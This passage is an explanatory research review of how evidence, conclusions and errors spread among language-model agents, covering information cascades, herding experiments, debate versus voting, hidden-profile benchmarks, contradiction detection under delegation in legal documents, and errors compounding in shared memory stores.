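In the revenue example, agent C could send A the four quarterly figures or only the sentence "revenue was 420 million". If C sends the figures, A can add them up, compare the total with the filing and see that one of the documents must be wrong. The sentence alone shows that C disagrees but not why, so if B has also reported 480 million, A may reasonably conclude that C made a mistake.

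### How a cascade begins

Since 1992, economists have used a simple model to study the sharing of conclusions, and *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on it. Agents take turns choosing between two answers that are initially equally likely. Each agent has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others' evidence. It also sees what earlier agents chose, but not their evidence. It picks the more probable answer, and in the version used here it tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

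The first agent follows its own evidence. The second agent makes the same choice if its evidence agrees. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second agent tosses a coin.

Suppose both agents choose X. The third agent can infer that the first agent's evidence pointed to X and that the second agent's probably did too. Even if its own evidence points to Y, X is more probable, by about 1.3 to 1, so it chooses X whatever its evidence. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice and also chooses X, as does every later agent. Economists call this a cascade. If the first two agents choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

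| Choices of the first two agents | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 59.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 19.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ | 21.0% |

A split only restarts the process, so 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 25 per cent, of cascades settle on the wrong answer. A cascade has almost always begun by the tenth agent, and adding a thousand more doesn't change its result. By contrast, a majority vote based on 15 independent pieces of evidence is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time.

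The agents in the cascade have just as much evidence between them, but most of it never affects a decision. If each agent had posted its evidence instead of its choice, the fifteenth agent would have had all 15 pieces and would also have been wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Seeing only the others' choices, it is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 30 per cent it could achieve alone. An aggregator that receives the choices will see near-unanimous agreement whether the cascade is right or wrong.

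The 25 per cent figure assumes that an agent flips a coin when the two answers are equally probable. In the version that Arghal and colleagues use, the agent follows its own evidence instead. The second agent's choice then always reveals its evidence, and the share of wrong cascades falls to about 16 per cent (0.3² divided by 0.7² + 0.3²).

A cascade can also end if an agent with better evidence joins. After two matching choices in the coin version, the chosen answer has a 75.3 per cent chance of being right. An agent whose evidence is right 80 per cent of the time should therefore trust its own evidence, and its choice will give later agents new information. This works only if the agents know how reliable the evidence is. In the revenue example, C would have to know that its quarterly statements are more reliable than an answer two colleagues agree on.

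### Herding in large groups of agents

The agents in this model calculate probabilities perfectly, but language models do not. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when they see one another's choices. They had 168,480 agents recommend songs. The agents ran on 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models.

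The researchers used software to generate 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training which ones were popular. Each agent played a person described by age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In most runs, the agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had, and every new recommendation raised the count for the next agent.

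For each model, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds", each of which started with no recommendations.

| Type of world | Worlds per model | Agents in each | Counts visible | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | No | Random |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Random |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Most recommended first |

The independent world shows how popular each song is when agents judge it without knowing what others chose. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the influenced worlds departed from this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

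Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the influenced world, *q* is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all the songs. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs would each get half the recommendations independently, a split of 80 to 20 gives a divergence of about 0.19 and a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.49, using natural logarithms.

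Every model's recommendations diverged significantly from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Models without special training in reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Listing popular songs first increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

Herding also made the results unpredictable. The researchers compared each song's share between every pair of parallel worlds. Random halves of the independent world gave almost the same shares, but worlds with visible counts developed different favourites, even though the model, songs and instructions were the same. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its share in the independent world did, for every model under strong influence and all but one under weak influence.

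The procedure helps explain this. Agents can recommend only songs they have picked from the list, however good the other songs' lyrics are, so an early lead brings a song more readers as well as more favourable judgements. When agents could pick 12 titles instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, although the main patterns remained. Agents that search the web face a similar limit, since they can judge only the documents they open.

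To test whether the herds corrected themselves, Hashemi and colleagues split each influenced world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. A herd that was correcting itself should match the independent ranking more closely in the later half. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Songs that were popular in the independent world still tended to do better in the influenced worlds, and longer runs might have produced more correction.

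More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent world, also fell as capability rose, with correlations of about −0.7 in both conditions. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that harder tasks, direct conversation or rewards for agreement could increase it. They also caution that even the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

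The researchers also compared the models with people, using data from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which visitors to a website could hear and download unfamiliar songs. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people under weak influence and four times under strong influence, although GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. The people's choices moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The comparison was not controlled, because the people heard different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. Hashemi and colleagues say only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

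The study measured song recommendations, not factual accuracy. Recommendations have no right answer, and an agent that recommends what others liked may be doing its job reasonably well. The results show that seeing earlier choices can strongly affect later ones, but not how often it would lead agents to accept a false revenue figure.

Research on questions with right answers gives some reason to worry about that too. Hashemi and colleagues cite *Easier to Mislead than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer caused more harmful changes of mind than peers who agreed on a right answer caused helpful ones. They also cite Hussain and Nielbo's (2026) comparison of 23 models, in which methods that made models resist wrong peers generally made them less likely to learn from right ones.

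### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers the question alone, then reads the others' responses and revises its own. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the benefit comes from this vote, although supporters of debate hope that agents will correct one another's mistakes.

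Their argument begins with a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer's tally for every response it has read that gave that answer, including its own.

Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five responses are right. When an agent adds these responses to its own points, the right answer has six points out of ten, which is still 60 per cent. If four responses are right, the figure rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are, it falls to 50 per cent. These changes balance out on average, so the expected belief in the right answer stays at 60 per cent. Mathematicians call a process with this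 property a martingale.

The result holds when an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all read one another. The agents must also update by counting responses, without judging which are better argued.

Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In the example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the discussion and 66.7 per cent after one round. The vote gets worse because the agents, though individually as accurate as before, now tend to be right or wrong together.

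Choi and colleagues tested debate on seven sets of questions covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five agents running on two small models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All agents read one another, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
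| All agents read one another, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some of the others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each agent reads only some of the others, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| A central agent combines the responses, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| A central agent combines the responses, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting without discussion had the best average with both models and costs less to run. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts.

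However, arithmetic accounts for much of the gap. With Qwen, voting without discussion was right on 99 per cent of the arithmetic questions, compared with 76 per cent after two rounds in which all agents read one another's answers. On the other six sets, the two methods were nearly equal with Qwen (73.2 and 73.4 per cent, calculated from the published scores), while with Llama, voting without discussion kept a lead of about 2.5 points. After a third round, Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell to 67 per cent, below the 81 per cent of a single agent, so discussion may have been actively harmful on these questions.

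A test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, also found no advantage for debate. When the researchers gave the agents different professional roles, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (84.2 against 82.4 per cent after two rounds) and much worse on school mathematics.

Choi and colleagues then changed the rules of debate so that agents that had given the right answer could not change it. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71 to 83 per cent. The rule requires already knowing the answers, but the result shows how much accuracy debate could gain by correcting errors without introducing new ones. In a more practical version, agents kept an answer if it matched the previous round's majority. This raised accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, almost as high as with the simple vote.

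### When discussion can help

The martingale result depends on agents weighting every response equally, so several researchers have looked for ways to give correct answers more influence.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that agents state their confidence. If confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. In the example above, suppose each of the three right answers adds 1.5 points to the tally and each of the two wrong ones adds 0.5. The right answer then has 7.5 of 10.5 points, or 71 per cent instead of 60.

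Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so they need training to state their confidence accurately. Zhu and colleagues rewarded two small models for giving right answers and for stating high confidence only when they were right. Averaged over the published test scores, debate with stated confidence was right 74.2 per cent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72.6 per cent for voting and 69.1 per cent for ordinary debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 70.3, 68.1 and 66.5 per cent.

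The training alone might explain some of this gain, so the researchers also trained versions to choose the best answer without the confidence reward. In debates that started from deliberately varied answers, the versions trained with that reward did better by about one to two points. The improvement therefore seems real but modest, and it depends on models judging their own reliability well.

They also proposed the varied starting answers, where the system draws ten answers and starts the debate with the five that differ most. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, though it doesn't change how agents influence one another. With Qwen, the share of debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent.

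In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues focus on what agents do after reading the others' responses. An agent that checks the arguments for itself can add information that a count of responses doesn't contain, and the paper includes this "private critique" in the tally. Suppose an agent's critique in the example is worth five points and gives four of them to the right answer, where its existing belief would have given three. The right answer now has 10 of the 15 points in the agent's tally, and the agent's belief in it rises from 60 to 67 per cent. More generally, if the critique gives the right answer δ more points than the existing belief would, the expected belief rises by δ divided by the new total.

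That total grows every round, so a critique of the same quality has less and less effect. The agents' answers also become more alike, which reduces the effective number of voters. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

To train models to criticize better, the researchers showed each model two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, usually with different answers, and rewarded it for then finding the right one. The table compares these models with versions trained only to solve problems alone. The scores were obtained using five agents and averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

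| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Solving alone | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Solving and critique | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Solving alone | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Solving and critique | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Solving alone | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Solving and critique | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Discussion made little difference without training in critique, much as Choi and colleagues would predict, but with training it improved on the vote's accuracy by up to 4.9 points. Even with training, debate slightly reduced the 4B model's accuracy on one of the four sets. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for critique, because an agent can check a proposed solution without consulting any other source.

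*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theory from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The theory treats each response as evidence about an underlying idea, such as the correct way to understand the question. According to the theory, agents that weigh the responses properly will move towards the truth if even one response fits the true idea better than it fits any alternative. Under some further conditions, debate then beats a vote.

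In the revenue example, a vote would always choose 480 million over 420 million. But if C shows its quarterly figures, A and B can check the addition and change their answers. Whether they do depends on if they weigh C's evidence or just count how many agents gave each answer. The theory assumes they weigh the evidence.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should discuss a problem only when discussion is likely to help. In their design, a lead agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if its word probabilities show that it was unsure. On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the design was right 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for a vote among seven answers and 74.8 per cent for ordinary debate. It used about a fifth as much text as the vote and less than a tenth as much as the debate.

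This saves effort, but it leaves confident mistakes unchecked. In tests with two models, answers in the highest confidence band were wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. A lead agent that reads 480 million in an official filing has no reason to assign that figure low confidence, so it would never ask C.

### Voting and consensus

Agents can end a discussion by voting on the proposed answers or by revising one answer until enough of them accept it. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents. Each group had three agents with different expert roles, all running on the same small model, Llama 3 8B.

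| Test | Type of task | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on knowledge tasks on average, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same facts, while voting lets them explore different lines of reasoning.

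The results support this division only loosely. The advantage of voting came almost entirely from reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and murder mysteries (MuSR), while the methods were equal on StrategyQA. On the knowledge tasks, the differences were often no larger than the variation between runs. Voting could start only after three rounds of discussion and took 3.4 on average, whereas consensus groups usually agreed within one or two. A quick consensus may mean that the agents accepted the first proposal without much checking.

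Other results suggest that agents agree too readily. Under approval voting, where agents could support as many answers as they liked, they often supported all of them, and 59 per cent of discussions ended without a decision. In another test, Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a group's final answer and asked whether they wanted to change it. Agents objected less often if they could also read the discussion that led to it, especially on StrategyQA, where the objection rate fell by 60 per cent.

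More objections would not necessarily have helped. Agents challenged about 75 per cent of the wrong answers the researchers had planted, but when they replaced a group's own answer, the results did not improve overall and got slightly worse on reasoning tasks.

### Drafting before discussion

In the standard version of these debates, one agent proposes an answer and the next can either improve it or suggest another. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that agents often just polished the first proposal, so they tried several ways to get more varied answers. They tested these on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and used a standard metric to measure how similar the agents' final answers were in meaning.

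| Method | Similarity of final answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discussion | 0.888 | – |
| Every agent drafts an answer alone, then all discuss | 0.870 | +3.3 points |
| Every agent drafts alone, then sees only the previous round's solutions | 0.845 | +7.4 points |
| Agents receive instructions to be critical | 0.843 | +1.1 points |
| Agents share their reasoning but not their answers | 0.916 | −6.4 points |

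Independent drafts helped, and limiting the later exchange helped more. This fits the cascade model, in which early choices stop later agents from using their own evidence. With independent drafts, every agent must commit to an answer before it can copy one. The drafts also give the aggregator a record of disagreements that discussion might otherwise hide, before anyone saves a shared answer for later agents.

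Variety alone doesn't explain the gains. Instructions to be critical made the answers as varied as the most successful method did, but produced no reliable improvement. These results come from one set of questions and one small model, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other systems.

The last row of the table is consistent with the case for sharing evidence instead of conclusions. All the agents in that row had the same question and the same model, so their reasoning contained no facts that the others lacked. An agent's argument can persuade others without giving them new evidence. In the cascade model, by contrast, each agent has a separate piece of evidence, and in the revenue example only C has the quarterly statements.

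## Whether contradictions are found when evidence is split between agents

The main objection to separating evidence is that agents can miss a contradiction between two documents if each agent reads only one. Each document can look sound on its own, like the filing and the quarterly statements in the revenue example, so each agent can report accurately without noticing the contradiction.

### Planted conflicts in legal documents

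Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often agents detect contradictions between documents. They used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, in which agents review business documents and write a report on the warning signs. The researchers took figures that appeared in several documents and changed them in only some places, creating 73 conflicts, with five to seven per task. The agents received the ordinary task instructions and no hint that the documents had been altered. A conflict counted as detected only if the report flagged the discrepancy, said that the figures needed reconciling and compared them accurately.

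The study compared three rules for delegating work. Under the first, a single agent read the documents and wrote the report. Under optional delegation, a lead agent could read documents itself, create worker agents and give them overlapping material. Under mandatory delegation, each worker read its own share of the documents, and the lead combined their findings without opening any documents. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic each did every task twice under each rule, with the same spending allowance. This gave the agents 438 chances to detect a conflict under each rule.

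| Share of the 438 cases | Single agent | Optional delegation | Mandatory delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both figures | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Mandatory delegation made it much more likely that at least one agent would read each figure, but the final reports flagged slightly fewer conflicts than a single agent's did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also found that two Anthropic models generally read more of a document collection when they delegated. The agents in that study chose whether to delegate, so delegation may not have caused the difference.

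Most of the evidence disappeared when the workers wrote their reports. Under mandatory delegation, workers had read both figures in 301 cases but passed on both in only 106 of them (35.2 per cent). Everything the workers reported reached the lead, so the missing figures were ones they had left out. It is reasonable to leave out a number that seems unremarkable, and a worker that has seen only one version of a number has no evidence that another version contradicts it.

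The published counts also imply that, under mandatory delegation, reports flagged a conflict only when the lead agent had received both figures. When a worker omitted a figure, no other agent recovered it.

The fall in detection from 16.2 to 13.2 per cent is less certain than this loss of evidence. It amounts to 13 of 438 cases, which were not independent because several conflicts came from each report. Detection fell with both OpenAI models but rose with Claude Haiku 5.5, from 15.8 to 17.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also point out that mandatory delegation forced the lead to use workers, divided the documents between them and kept the lead from reading the sources, all at once. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most. The conflicts were numerical and planted in 11 tasks, so the results don't show how often agents would miss other kinds of contradiction. A language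 model graded the reports, and a manual inspection found three cases where it had credited a different comparison from the planted one.

### One worker or several

The researchers also separated conflicts in which one worker had read both figures from those in which different workers had read them, then looked up the single agent's results on the same conflicts. The last two rows of the table group the cases by who supplied the figures to the lead. The case counts in those rows are calculated from the published percentages.

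| Under mandatory delegation | Cases | Detected with mandatory delegation | Detected by the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both figures | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| Lead received both from one worker | 72 | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Lead received them from different workers | 35 | 17.1% | 28.6% |

Delegation helped when both figures went to the same worker but hurt when they were split between workers. Workers left out at least one figure in 73.2 per cent of the split cases, compared with 50.5 per cent when one worker had read both.

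The comparison gives mandatory delegation an advantage, because the researchers selected cases in which its workers had read both figures, whereas the single agent may never have opened one of the documents. The single agent still detected nearly twice as many of the split conflicts.

Two conflicting figures that started with different workers could still end up with one worker before reaching the lead. For example, a worker might find another's figure in a shared draft or work it out by arithmetic. The final reports flagged 19 split conflicts, and the published counts imply that at least 13 of these reached the lead through a single worker who had obtained both figures.

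### Why a lead can miss a conflict between two reports

Surprisingly, leads flagged only six of the 35 conflicts for which they had received both figures from different workers. The most likely explanation is that a worker with both figures has often found the conflict already. It may report that the two documents disagree, so the lead only has to repeat the warning. When the figures arrive in separate reports, the lead has to compare them without being alerted to a conflict. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and 35 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

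The lead also has many comparisons to choose from. If the workers' reports together contain 200 figures, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and very few of these describe the same quantity. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) identifies the number of candidate pairs as one of two main obstacles to checking financial disclosures automatically. The other is working out what each figure means. Its system first narrows down the candidates with a filter that takes little compute, then closely examines the ones that remain. A lead that reads reports from beginning to end has no such procedure.

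Documents also describe the same fact in different ways. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested methods for finding contradictions planted in legal documents and found that contradictions between documents remained difficult to find because the context varied.

A model may also need to reason at greater length to use what it has received. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave a model a complete but compressed table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and asked for one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when allowed up to eight times as much text for reasoning. A lead agent that uses most of its tokens to write the report may likewise have too few left to compare figures.

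### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that groups of people tend to leave out facts that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. When everyone read the full descriptions, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A.

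In other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student. The members of each group still had all eight good points between them, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18 per cent of these 38 groups chose A.

This is partly because a fact known to several people has more chances to come up. If each student who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one student comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that favour the option they already prefer. In the experiment, most students initially preferred one of A's rivals, so the discussion tended to strengthen the wrong preference.

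Researchers call such tasks hidden profiles. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed that groups discuss shared information more than unshared information and do worse when information is split. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

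### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this kind of experiment into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks for groups of agents. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. One knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents have to combine these facts to rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves only the road up the hill.

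Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1 per cent. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone poorly predicted how well its groups would do.

To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues tested several changes on 18 of the tasks.

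| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes the discussion each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once all the facts were in the discussion, both models usually combined them correctly. The summaries helped Gemini much more than GPT-4.1, but they could include only facts that an agent had already mentioned.

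In the third method, each agent shared one or two facts it considered relevant and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and voted. Agents did not have to share everything or know which facts the others lacked. General instructions worked less well. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from about 23 to 47 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for single agents with all the facts.

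Discussion helped larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven, although most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

Some of the difficulty comes from the design of the benchmark. The agents' instructions limited each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that other agents had different facts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

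People had similar trouble on three of the tasks. After discussion, they chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly 23.3 per cent of the time on the same tasks. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a clearer difference between human and model groups on the Wason task, a logic puzzle. When only one member had considered an answer, human groups almost always brought it up, and did so early. Groups of language models often settled on another answer before any member mentioned it.

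### What a report has to contain

Fuller reports could prevent many of these failures, but not if they only add more conclusions. Chu and Shen show why with an example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely. Asked whether the order is correct, each agent rightly answers that the probability is 50 per cent. The agents can't find out whether the order is correct by combining these answers, but they can by exchanging the names of the connectors.

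Chu and Shen define the information lost in this way as

*R*(*P*) − *R*(*U*),

where *R*(*P*) is the lowest average prediction error possible from the agents' probabilities and *R*(*U*) is the lowest possible from the underlying facts. They measure error by log loss, which penalizes a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to what turned out to be true. In the connector example, the loss is log 2, or one bit, which is all the information needed to answer the question.

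For other questions, no information is lost when agents share only their conclusions. If three sensors give independent readings of whether a machine is working, each agent can report a probability, and an aggregator can recover the exact combined probability. Conclusions are enough when each piece of evidence bears on the answer by itself and the pieces err independently. The two sides of a contradiction don't meet the first condition, because their significance comes from comparing them.

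In an experiment with more detailed orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications did so in all 60. The agents' contexts stayed separate in both versions.

Sharing raw facts also lets agents catch one another's mistakes. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of agents that each held part of the data for a calculation, and found that they could organize their communication well and still get the result wrong. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives an example from this benchmark, in which four agents count how often the word "delta" occurs in their lists. Before training, they repeated one another's counts, including a wrong one, and agreed on 18. After the agents were trained to share missing information, one reported a count of zero but also posted its list, which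 contained the word twice. A teammate corrected the count, and the group reached the correct total of five.

Summaries lose more information when agents write them from earlier summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that, in tests with six models, writing each summary from the original record removed most of the loss in successive handoffs. C's four quarterly figures might become "revenue grew steadily to 120 million a quarter" and then "revenue grew steadily", but an agent with access to C's original notes could still recover the figures.

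Agents can also make more mistakes when a longer report adds to their context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates this effect from the loss of evidence in a summary. It compares an agent that starts from a summary with one that starts from the full record, then adjusts for the errors that the longer record would be expected to cause. Even if the two agents do equally well, the summary may have lost useful evidence, because the shorter context can make up for the loss.

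### Overlapping reading and full merging

Calculations from the study of legal documents show that mandatory delegation missed 380 of the 438 conflicts. In about half of the missed conflicts, workers had read both figures but did not report both. In just over a third, the workers had not read both. In about an eighth, the lead received both figures but missed the conflict.

Fuller reports address the largest group. Each worker could list every revenue, date and price it finds, with the source, even if nothing looks wrong. But the lead would then receive many more pairs from different workers, and it did badly on that kind of evidence. So the lists would help most if software or a dedicated agent compared them, as some conflict-preserving stores do. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing structured reports next.

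A lead can also ask for what it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table and another knew which entry mattered. When messages had to be short, the pair answered all 100 questions correctly if the agent without the table asked for the entry first, compared with 74 if the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the question. Writing the table more compactly worked just as well as asking. A lead that has read 480 million in A's report could ask C for the four quarterly figures, but only if it thinks to check them.

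When workers' reading overlaps, one worker can see both sides of a conflict, so the lead doesn't have to think of comparing them. For example, if a designer divides the documents into four equal blocks and gives each worker two, six workers can cover every pair of blocks, so any two documents share at least one reader. Each worker reads half of the material, and together they read everything three times. Ten blocks would require 45 workers, each reading a fifth of the material, and together they would read everything nine times.

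Even this wouldn't guarantee that the system would find the revenue mistake. If the filing and the four quarterly statements were spread over three or more blocks, no worker would have them all. Grouping documents by subject would put them together using fewer resources, but the designer would have to know in advance which documents belong together.

The success of optional delegation partly supports overlapping access, although much of it comes from one model. Claude Haiku 5.5 created workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8 per cent as a single agent to 30.1 per cent. The OpenAI models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers hardly ever reported both figures of a pair. GPT-5.6 Luna still improved from 15.8 to 23.3 per cent, so the lead agent must have found most of the contradictions through its own reading.

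A full merge, which puts all the evidence in one context, is most useful when nobody can predict which facts will need comparing, or when the answer depends on many documents at once. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) likewise treats links between parts of a text as a limit on splitting it up, along with errors models make within each part and when combining the results.

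Merging the evidence in one agent doesn't ensure that it will notice a conflict. The single agents in the legal study read both figures in 220 cases and flagged 71 conflicts in all, so they missed at least two thirds of the conflicts they had read. GPT-5.6 Luna read both figures 69.9 per cent of the time but flagged only 15.8 per cent of the conflicts. It may no longer have had the first figure in its context when it reached the second. The study recorded whether an agent had ever read each figure, not whether both were in its context at once.

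The order in which evidence arrives can also matter, at least for people. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave individuals three lists of facts about candidates for a professorship. Of those who received all three lists together, 78 per cent chose the best candidate. Of those who first read one misleading list and stated a preference before receiving the other two, only 25 per cent did. Each group had fewer than 20 people. If language models behave similarly, an agent that has not yet answered the question should make the final comparison.

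## What happens to an error once it is written down for others

When an agent finishes, its context normally disappears, along with any mistakes it has not passed on. But if it writes a mistake to a shared store, agents that start days later can still read it. They see the entry but not how the first agent arrived at it, so they may take it for an established fact.

### The path of one wrong figure

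In the revenue example, suppose agent A saves the filing's mistyped figure of $480 million to a persistent store. The previous year's revenue was $400 million.

| Step | New entry | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| A writes down what it read | "Revenue was 480 million, according to the annual filing" | 420 million |
| D retrieves the entry and works out growth | "Revenue grew by 20 per cent" | 5 per cent |
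| A model that tidies the store condenses both entries | "Revenue of 480 million, up by a fifth" | 420 million, up by a twentieth |
| E retrieves the summary and makes a forecast | "Revenue should reach 576 million next year" | 441 million |

D and E calculate correctly, but the error grows from 60 million to 135 million. The summary no longer mentions the filing, so E doesn't know which document to check. Without derivation links, correcting A's entry would leave the growth rate and the forecast wrong, and a search for "480" wouldn't find the forecast.

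### A preference that passed from one agent to the next

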